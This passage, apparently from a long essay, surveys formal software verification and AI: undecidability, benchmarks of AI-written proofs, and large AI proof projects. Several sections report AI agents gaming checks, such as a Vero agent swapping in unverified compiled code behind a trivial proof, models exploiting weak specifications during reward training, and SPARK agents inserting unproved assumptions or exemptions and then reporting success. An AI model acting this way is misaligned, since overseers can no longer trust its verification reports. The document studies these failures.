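Determining what such programs return is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether a compactly described finite system can ever reach a forbidden state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, though the time may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Complexity theorists generally expect that no such method exists, and if they are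 right, no AI will have one.

A worst-case result doesn't determine how hard any particular program is. We don't need eight evaluations to see that the program above returns true, because choosing b = true makes the last line true whatever a and c are. Seeing this would take no longer if the program had another 97 variables that b made irrelevant. We can't infer from the worst case how often such shortcuts exist in ordinary software, or how many a better reasoner would find.

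A program can be hard to verify even when it has finitely many possible inputs. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a ten-line program that takes an even number above 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. The program never crashes if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the 18th century, is true. When the essay appeared, people knew that the program never crashes on 32-bit numbers, but not whether the same held for 64-bit numbers.

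The program consists of two small functions, one of which tests whether a number is prime and is easy to verify. All the difficulty comes from combining them. The essay also cites a more general 2005 result. For systems built from several communicating finite machines, the effort of verification probably can't be made to depend only on the number of parts. Tegmark and Omohundro were right that splitting a proof makes the search much shorter, but not every correct program splits into parts that are easy to recombine. An AI that writes its own program can choose one that splits this way.

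### Whether people can do more

Some logicians and philosophers have believed that human mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can reach. Emil Post, who developed much of the theory of undecidable problems, wrote in 1941 that "The Logical Process is Essentially Creative", according to an essay in Inference. If they are right, people working with an AI could verify programs that the AI never could alone.

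The best-known argument comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. For any sound proof system S, the program `seek`, given its own text, runs forever, but S can't prove that it does. A mathematician who follows the reasoning can see that it runs forever, and so knows something that S doesn't prove. Since the same holds for every such system, no system captures everything a mathematician can know. Penrose concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. *Alan Turing* notes widespread disagreement about whether people really see these truths.

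The main reply is that the mathematician has shown only that `seek` runs forever if S is sound. S can prove a very similar statement, that `seek` runs forever if S is consistent. To prove that `seek` runs forever without that condition, the mathematician has to know that S is sound, and people have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege believed in the axioms of his own system until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

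A mathematician's reasoning might also match a formal system so complicated that the mathematician could neither write it down nor recognize a description of it. They couldn't then construct the version of `seek` that defeats their own reasoning, which is the first step of the argument. Another reply is that people make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never prove anything false, and it would be unfair to compare an infallible machine with a mathematician who is allowed to guess.

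Turing's and Feferman's sequences don't fix the argument either. The stronger systems in them prove more, but *Progressions of theories*, a post on a logicians' mailing list, explains that such a system expresses our knowledge only if we know that its label stands for a genuine stage. People have no known method for recognizing all such labels, and no algorithm can do it.

None of this proves that minds are algorithms. But the only known programs that people can prove correct and a computer can't, given the same axioms, are ones that depend on the computer's own answer, like those of Panigrahy and Sharan. Neither people nor computers have been able to determine whether some machines as small as Antihydra halt.

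### What every verifier misses

Every sound verifier, including a superintelligent AI, misses some correct program, as `late_error` showed. It is easy to build a better verifier that accepts one such program immediately and otherwise behaves like the old one. The new verifier is also sound, so it misses a different correct program. An AI could keep improving its verifier forever, in this way or in much more useful ones. But if a single algorithm generates the whole series of verifiers, another algorithm can run them all side by side and accept any program that at least one of them accepts. This combined verifier is sound if every verifier in the series is, so it misses some correct program, which every verifier in the series must also miss.

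For every correct program there is a sound verifier that accepts it, but no sound verifier accepts them all.

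## How AI systems score on tests of verified programming

Researchers have to measure how often AI systems fail on ordinary programs, because the theorem doesn't determine it. In some tests, the AI receives a specification and a finished program and writes only the proof, while in others it writes the program too. It then submits its work to a checker. Scores range from nearly 0 to 100%, partly because of this difference in what the AI has to write. The time, tools and number of attempts allowed also have a large effect.

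### Nine models and three languages

Bursuc and colleagues published a test in 2025 with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. Most require a single function, and a typical solution takes fewer than 100 lines. The researchers discarded specifications that failed quality checks and gave the rest to nine models. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and ten at one especially hard set. It received the checker's error messages after each failure but had no other tools.

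| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the last column, which combines the results of nine models. No single model did that well, but the combined figure is still meaningful because anyone willing to pay for all nine could run them and keep whatever the checker accepts. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, and GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those.

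Harder problems in Lean don't fully explain the gap between the languages. The researchers tested nearly all the problems from the VERINA benchmark in all three languages, and at least one model solved 87.3% of them in Dafny, 46.8% in Verus and 25.4% in Lean. Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps automatically, and its integers have no size limit. In Verus, a proof must also rule out overflow, the fault that made the OCaml factorial wrong for n = 30. Verus is also newer, so models have had less Verus code to train on. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean can always see the remaining goals, whereas the models got feedback only five times.

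Some of the solved tasks were easier than they appeared. The researchers inspected a small sample by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Training a model on such tasks makes the problem worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model retry with Dafny's feedback, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

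### More attempts and better tools

The low Lean scores depended heavily on the test conditions. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under roughly the original conditions, with reasoning switched off. When it could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Mathlib, it solved 60.3% within ten model calls and 95.0% within 50.

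The hardest group had 62 tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of them within 10 calls, 20 within 20, 42 within 30 and 54 within 50. Someone who stopped the test at 20 calls might have concluded that two-thirds of these tasks were beyond the model. More calls helped weaker models less. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 11 tasks, even with 50 calls.

DafnyBench is an easier kind of test because it supplies the program. The AI has to restore the loop invariants and other hints that were deleted from 782 verified Dafny programs. Claude 3 Opus scored 68% in 2024. A year later, Bursuc and colleagues measured 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 96.8% for all the models they tried combined.

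*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for a system that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro for up to 20 attempts per program. The paper reports a gain of 6.5 percentage points over the strongest earlier result, but it omits Claude Opus 4.1's 89.2%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. The 96.8% figure pools results from several models, so it isn't directly comparable with 92.7%.

AxDafny scored lower when it had to write the program too. On 250 problems from programming competitions, it produced verified solutions to 56.4%, ranging from 75% of the easy ones to 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 alone solved 11.6%, but it had only one attempt.

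Many of the verified programs ran too slowly to pass the original competition tests. Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on those tests. Of these, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The conversion to Python caused some of the slowness, and the specifications didn't limit running time.

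### From functions to libraries

One way to prevent this is to tell the AI what kind of algorithm to use. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added such instructions to existing benchmarks and counted a task as solved only if the program followed them. The best system solved 77.2% of the tasks in VERINA and 48.1% of those in AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms.

Li and colleagues also had the AI plan the program and the proof together, because the form of a program affects how hard it is to prove. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list can compare the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof is then a direct induction on the postcondition. It can also go through the list while keeping track of the largest number so far. That program is shorter, but its proof needs a more general lemma about every possible starting value. If the AI writes the code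 first, this difficulty may not appear until the proof fails. Joint planning raised the success rate by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods, for all four models and all three benchmarks they tried.

The third benchmark consists of core functions from 108 real software libraries, with specifications that often involve several functions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 22.2%, with a limit of three hours and $30 per library.

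Proofs about existing projects are also hard. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from real Lean repositories, where a proof may depend on many project-specific definitions. According to the Utopia Group's benchmark page, the best model proved 41% when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 35% when given the whole repository. Finding the relevant material was therefore only a small part of the difficulty.

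### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Thirty of the repositories are based on Python projects, and the other 13 on projects already verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. A simple example of a specification is that creating an account that doesn't already exist gives it a balance of 0. Proving this requires the functions that create accounts and look up balances to work together correctly.

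The AI agents could edit files and run Lean, and had 90 minutes per repository. A repository counted as finished only if the agent proved every specification, since an unproved specification could mean the code has a bug. In a second version of the test, the agents received finished code and had to write only the proofs.

| Model | Repositories finished, code and proofs | Repositories finished, proofs only | Specifications proved, code and proofs | Specifications proved, proofs only |
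|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | 25 | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 at its highest effort proved seven out of every eight specifications but left 16 repositories unfinished. Its failures were concentrated, with nine of the 16 still having more than ten unproved specifications, often because several depended on the same missing invariant.

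Finished repositories relied heavily on shared lemmas. In the median finished repository, more than 70% of the lines of proof belonged to lemmas the agent had introduced. In 65 of the 82 successful runs, at least one lemma helped to prove five or more specifications. Ye and colleagues used one successful set of proofs to measure how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed. In other runs that required both code and proofs, agents proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no lemma, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

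One repository is a contract that records deposits in a tree. GPT-5.5 proved all 79 specifications with about 6,000 lines of proof and 99 lemmas. One specification requires that making a batch of deposits gives the same result as making them one at a time. A direct induction fails because each step also depends on the state so far being valid, so the agent proved a stronger statement that combined five facts.

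No agent found the invariant for another contract, a digital piggy bank that holds money until its owner smashes it. In both versions of the test, all four models proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same six. Each of the 17 is about a single call to the contract. For example, only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The other six are about every state the system can reach or every sequence of events. For example, the balance the contract records must always equal the money it holds. Proving these six required an invariant that every call preserves.

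### Provable but slow

The proof was sometimes much easier when agents could write their own program. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but takes 409 lines and needs a complicated invariant. Given that code, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications. When they could write their own, both versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 proved all 19. Each wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, which is easier to prove correct because it does almost exactly what the specification describes. This method is far too slow for even 20 workers, who can be assigned in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways.

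For a library of sorted lists, GPT-5.5 similarly replaced binary search with a scan from the start of the list, and sorted by inserting one item at a time. It proved all 49 specifications for these programs, compared with 24 for the reference code.

These results support the view that an author can avoid hard proofs by choosing a program that is easier to verify, but that program may be slow. A user who needs speed has to require it in the specification or in a separate test.

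Writing the code also gave agents more ways to fail. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications about Huffman coding, a compression method, when it was given the code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, and it scored 0 because the repository didn't compile.

### Faulty specifications and forbidden shortcuts

An agent can fail a test because the test itself is wrong. Vero therefore includes an audit that lets agents submit a formal proof that the reference code violates a specification, that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. In one repository, "=" was valid padding under one specification, but another required the program to reject a range of characters that included "=". GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both.

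Audits during development found 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, although people had already reviewed them. Most were mistranslations or lacked a necessary condition on the input. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before running the tests reported above, but the audit can't detect a specification that is too weak.

The grader also rejected 368 results that Lean had accepted, because they depended on axioms outside a short approved list. Most of these used a command that compiles and runs a calculation instead of having the kernel check it, so the compiler must also be trusted. GPT-5.5 lost 28 of 53 specifications this way on a repository for Base58, a text encoding. Ye and colleagues call rejected proofs "cheating", which seems harsh for this shortcut, since it is a normal feature of Lean and their example proves a true statement.

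During the benchmark's development, an agent submitted a program with a valid proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that did not apply to the code that ran. The task was to find the path through a network with the lowest total weight. The agent defined its function as the total weight of such a path, if one exists, which makes the proof trivial but gives no way to calculate the answer. It then used a feature of Lean that makes the compiled program run different code, in this case an ordinary path-finding algorithm that it had not verified. The program agreed with the reference code on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have revealed the substitution. The grader now rejects any submission that uses this feature.

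### Newer systems

Vero's scores are for models that AI companies have since replaced with stronger ones. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs in Lean, four systems had reached 100% by October 29, 2026. Scores on tests of program proofs have risen just as fast. Logical Intelligence reports a score of 100% on VERINA in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system running Claude Fable 5 has also settled all 189 VERINA tasks. The system receives a statement, usually about a program, and tries to prove it true or false, but it doesn't write programs. An agent can pass parts of the work to other agents, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 of them. The system also settled 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a collection of logical conditions from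 real verification projects. Systems in an earlier study of that collection had proved at most 3%.

AI systems had solved nearly all of the older tests, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one. AI agents wrote Rust solutions to programming problems and specifications for those solutions, and a tool translated the Rust into Lean. These translations keep details that textbook versions leave out, such as fixed-size integers and array accesses that might fail. The system had 30 minutes per statement and proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false because an AI wrote them, but the system failed to refute any of them.

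### Whether undecidability explains the failures

A task in these benchmarks could be impossible because the statement to be proved is true but has no proof in Lean, and it would look much like a task that is only difficult. Many of the failed tasks were later solved, which suggests that most were only difficult. GPT-5.4 solved most of the large-number tasks once it had more calls. In an earlier round of Vero, GPT-5.5 failed to prove seven specifications of the deposit contract, all because it lacked the same lemma, and it proved them in a later round.

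The time limit explains some of the failures, especially for weaker models. In the median Vero run with code to write, Claude Opus 4.8 had only 195 lines of proof after half an hour and 811 at the end, and it never attempted a proof for most of the specifications it failed. Time mattered less for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, which finished 27 repositories, 25 of them in the first 45 minutes, half the time allowed.

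Agents also persisted with poor choices. In a repository about polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 tried in 16 separate files to prove that a function it had written matched the reference version. It could have replaced its function with a copy of the reference, which would have made the proof trivial.

Of the 43 repositories, ten were not finished by any model in either version of the test, and they contain 219 specifications that no model proved. Five of the ten, with 135 of those specifications, come from projects that people had already verified in another language. Proofs of the original versions therefore exist, although translation into Lean can introduce mistakes. For the other five, which come from Python, nobody has shown that all the remaining specifications can be proved.

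Like the termination competition, these tests can't show how common unprovable programs are in ordinary software. Their makers chose tasks they expected to be provable, and Vero also leaves out most programs whose parts run at the same time, because they are hard to translate into Lean. But where a proof is already known, undecidability can't explain the AI's failure to find one. None of the models proved any of the 82 specifications about the construction of the real numbers, the largest unproved group, which come from a project that people had already formalized in Rocq.

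## AI proofs about software in use

Benchmark tasks are usually small or trimmed to fit the test, but AI systems have also proved things about software that people rely on. That work is usually compared with the seL4 kernel of 2009, whose 200,000-line proof took 20 person-years, while designing and implementing the kernel took about two. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that the proof took this much longer even though the project was large enough for its engineers to become experienced. Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes, so the seL4 team had to structure its proofs to make them easier to repair.

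### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test uses a short program, called a harness, to pass the random bytes to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that they had turned these tests into statements to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The proofs cover 239 harnesses. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry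 Points* (2026).

In the procedure described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It also inserts checks that make the program crash as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined, because such errors can otherwise cause damage without being noticed. A tool then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data. Nobody writes a specification for the individual library. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

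Each theorem requires the program to halt, so proving it also settles a halting question. The proof covers more inputs than any search could try, a number with more than 150 million digits.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People don't need to read the proofs, but they must trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer that runs it. The models cover only single-threaded programs with no separately loaded libraries. The proofs don't strictly apply to the same library compiled for another type of processor, and most laptops and phones don't use RISC-V.

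### Bugs and patches

When Claude found a real bug, the theorem was false, so Claude patched the library. The tool then generated a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proved it. An agent allowed to patch a library could make it reject every input, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log of all patches for people to audit.

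Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely to try. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes, as well as specifications that Claude could not prove. Some attempts failed, so the 239 successes are not a success rate. When Lim and colleagues wrote their paper in November, proofs were public for 32 of the 123 libraries. If Claude had to patch a library, the proof covers the version people run only after the maintainers adopt the patch.

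When a library later changes, keeping its proof up to date becomes a problem again. Langley argues that the content of a proof hardly matters once its statement is right, so an AI could write a new proof instead of carefully maintaining the old one. That is plausible, but Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs, and the inability to reuse a proof when libraries share code, among the things that need to improve before verification becomes routine.

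### What can go wrong without a crash

Proving that a program doesn't crash is much weaker than proving that it is correct. A sorting program that always returns the empty list never crashes, but it has a logic bug. Logic bugs break the rules for how software should behave, and often nobody has written those rules down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

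A harness can narrow this gap by crashing on purpose when a result is wrong. Many existing harnesses compress some data, decompress it, and crash if the result differs from the original. A proof that such a harness never crashes also proves that decompression restores the original data. In principle, a harness could check any condition that a program can test, such as whether a list is in order. But developers wrote the existing harnesses to test their libraries quickly with random data, and they may not check most of what a library should do.

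Lim and colleagues also object that a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library. Their example is a small made-up library that lets a program open a stream of bytes, read from it in pieces and close it. Each read should copy no more bytes than remain, but the library mistakenly compares the request with the length of the whole stream. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 of them, twice. After the first read, 24 bytes remain. The second request passes the faulty check because 40 is less than 64, so the library copies 40 bytes and runs 16 past the end. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. Claude's method could prove that the harness never crashes, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

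Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs to see how much real harnesses leave out. On average, 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs appeared in its harness. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the share was 6.5%. These figures may understate how much code the proofs cover, because a single call to a function that reads a file can run much of the library's internal code. They may also overstate it, because a function in the harness can run under only one set of circumstances.

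Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close", and skip any that a well-behaved program wouldn't give at that point. A proof about such a harness would cover every legal series of calls. They built these harnesses for the 29 libraries, which raised the average share of functions to 89.3%. Ordinary testing with the harnesses has already exposed new bugs.

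They haven't proved that any of these harnesses is crash-free, and have released them as challenges for others. Such a proof requires an invariant that holds after every legal call. In the made-up library, for instance, the current position must never go past the end of the stream. The piggy bank contract in the Vero benchmark also needed such an invariant, and no agent found it.

### Proving what software should do

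Two proofs from Anthropic's project cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib compression format. It also produced a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches came from known edge cases. The proof couldn't reveal these differences because it compares the interpreter with a formal description of CPython, not with CPython itself.

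Writing such a description is hard because Python has no precise definition apart from what CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November 2026, other agents had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, and the accepted work covered about 16% of CPython. The project had also produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, though, not CPython itself.

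Like Anthropic and Theorem, Google DeepMind avoided the need for a copy by working on machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal, without changing its code. Two of these properties go far beyond not crashing. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read past messages, and post-compromise security means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

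An agent guided by people wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without supervision. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times as many lines as the seL4 kernel. The result also does not cover the whole library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the compiled program was a harness for one-to-one messaging.

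The best candidate for a direct comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system used mainly for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the kernel and a program running on it. Claude Code wrote the proof in 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times as many lines as the seL4 proof has. The researchers designed the overall argument and many of its intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper in total. They emphasize that they proved one precise theorem, and that it doesn't show xv6 has no bugs.

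### Security software written by agents

An AI that writes its own software can choose code that is easy to prove correct. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, the subset of Ada that GNATprove can verify. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote encryption routines, several network protocols and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system. Philipp gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

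GNATprove confirmed 49,280 logical conditions, known as proof obligations, for a collection of 77,700 lines of code. A person had written the code and specification for one component, a hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations. The strength of the guarantee varied from one component to another:

| Component | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | the output matches a mathematical model | official test cases |
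| Hash map | the behavior matches an abstract model | unit tests |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM, designed to resist quantum computers | no run-time errors | official test cases |
| SSH, IKEv2 and TLS 1.3 network protocols | no run-time errors | communication with independent software |

Run-time errors here include overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses and reads from variables that have no value yet. So the main guarantee for every network protocol and every quantum-resistant scheme was again close to "does not crash".

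Philipp estimates, from FrodoKEM alone, that the work needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar implementation and prove it free of run-time errors, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting the time spent on reviewing and on building reusable instructions for the agents. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". It involves one component and a weak property, and it gives little indication of how much work a full correctness proof like seL4's would take. For FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together, Philipp spent 16 hours and paid only about €150 for computing.

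### Defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM has several security settings, and part of the program packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest setting. GNATprove confirmed every proof obligation, because packing the wrong number of bits causes no run-time error. The official test cases for the smallest setting also passed, and the mistake showed up only in those for the larger settings.

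The SSH program had a subtler fault. To create encryption keys, both computers in an SSH connection combine several values in a fixed order and hash the result. The agent swapped two of the values. Every obligation passed, and so did the initial handshake, which doesn't depend on that order. The first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, then failed. Testing the program against itself would not have revealed the fault, because both copies would have made the same swap.

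Both faults violated requirements that the specification left out. GNATprove could have caught them with a stronger specification. The specifications for Signal, for example, cover some properties of a whole protocol. Other requirements are harder to state in terms of inputs and outputs. An encryption program can return the right answer every time and still reveal its key through small differences in how long it takes. Philipp used two timing tools to look for such leaks and made the agents repair any they found, but these tools can't prove that none remain.

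The agents also bypassed some of the proofs. While working on ML-KEM, an agent inserted commands that made GNATprove assume conditions it had failed to prove, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. Agents later marked large parts of the code as exempt from proof, which had much the same effect. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs exemptions, so an automatic ban wasn't practical and a person had to keep checking.

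A failed proof didn't always mean the code was faulty. GNATprove's solvers couldn't settle two conditions, one about positions in an ML-KEM array and one about rearranging an 8-by-8 grid of bits in AES, but the agents proved both in Isabelle.

### A specification taken from the source

The specification is less of a problem when the task is to translate an existing program, because the original determines what the translation should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* tested this idea on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook whose definitions and theorems are written in Rocq. AI models had to translate all 1,276 statements into Lean and prove that each translation was equivalent to the original.

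A program called rocq-dove generated the theorem to prove for each statement. The AI wrote the Lean version, another tool converted it back to Rocq, and the AI then proved in Rocq that the two versions matched. People had to review the general rule for what counts as a match, but they didn't have to write 1,276 specifications.

Rocq-dove requires the parts of a translated statement to correspond to the parts of the original. Requiring only that each statement imply the other would let any true statement match every other true statement. An AI could then translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "1 = 1", as long as the compiler was correct.

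More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. A model never succeeded when it tried to translate a statement and more than nine of its dependencies at once. Theorem therefore gave the model finished translations and proofs of the dependencies, so that it had to handle only one new statement at a time.

The models completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that verifying the translations by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, and calculates that the workflow was over 350 times as fast. The estimate is roughly consistent with well-known verification projects, which by Theorem's count produced a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, the textbook's 6,000 lines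 would take a little over two person-years. But the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, and exclude the work of building rocq-dove.

The textbook isn't software in use, and Theorem acknowledges that the exercises differ from real engineering. The method would also be useful for real software, for instance when a company wants to move an old program to a new language. But a faithful translation would carry over every mistake in the old program, such as a wrong payroll calculation.

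### Why undecidability did not stop these projects

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it crashes, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. The argument about containing a superintelligence uses a program, `halt_harm`, that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then does harm. If `halt_harm` crashed instead of doing harm, it would crash exactly when the arbitrary program halted. Equivalence, which lf-lean had to establish, is undecidable too. A simpler property mainly makes specifications easier to write and many proofs easier to find.

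These projects can succeed because they work on particular programs and can leave some of them unproved. Claude could give up on a harness, and people could solve the six statements that blocked lf-lean. The programs also weren't arbitrary. Someone who writes a library usually has a reason to think that it won't read past the end of an array, and although the reason is sometimes wrong, a proof can often follow it. In lf-lean, the AI wrote the translation, so it could stay close enough to the original to keep the proof manageable.

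When existing code is correct but awkward to verify, agents can also verify a rewritten version. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about 22 functions in liblzma, a compression library. One important function jumps into the middle of a loop, which the verification tool doesn't support. The project replaced it with a 338-line version that explicitly tracks which step comes next, and agents proved that version safe. People had to approve every change to the specifications.

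The safety proof for that function therefore applies only to the replacement. To get the same guarantee, users of the original have to prove that the two are equivalent or switch to the replacement.

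## What has gone wrong in software that was proved correct

Like the proofs about liblzma, every proof about software protects users only under certain conditions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists what must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. This trusted base includes the specification, the tools that check the proof and build the program, and everything the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Most products also contain code that no proof covers, and a bug there can harm users even though the proof is still valid.

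### Two early studies

A proof about a program's source code usually depends on the compiler, because a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The programs avoided everything the C standard leaves undefined or unspecified, so each had exactly one right result. If a program gave different results under different compilers, at least one compiler was wrong. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

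CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, also produced wrong code, but the errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The middle stages, where a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster, had bugs in every other compiler tested and none in CompCert. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study's result that Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 development version after about six years of processor time. Later testing found milder problems. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer mentions missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error, which is a nuisance but doesn't produce a wrong program.

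Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, written mostly in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written mostly in Rocq. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program after a signal from the operating system |
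| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Some of the 11 bugs came from a wrong model of the network. Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, but its algorithm depended on a reliable network. Suppose one client stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. If the network delivers the first update again, a server may put "NA" back. A third client can then see the reply but not the request it answers, which the system was supposed to prevent.

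Other bugs were ordinary careless mistakes in unverified code. In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would treat the text after it as a separate command. Later requests then returned other keys' values.

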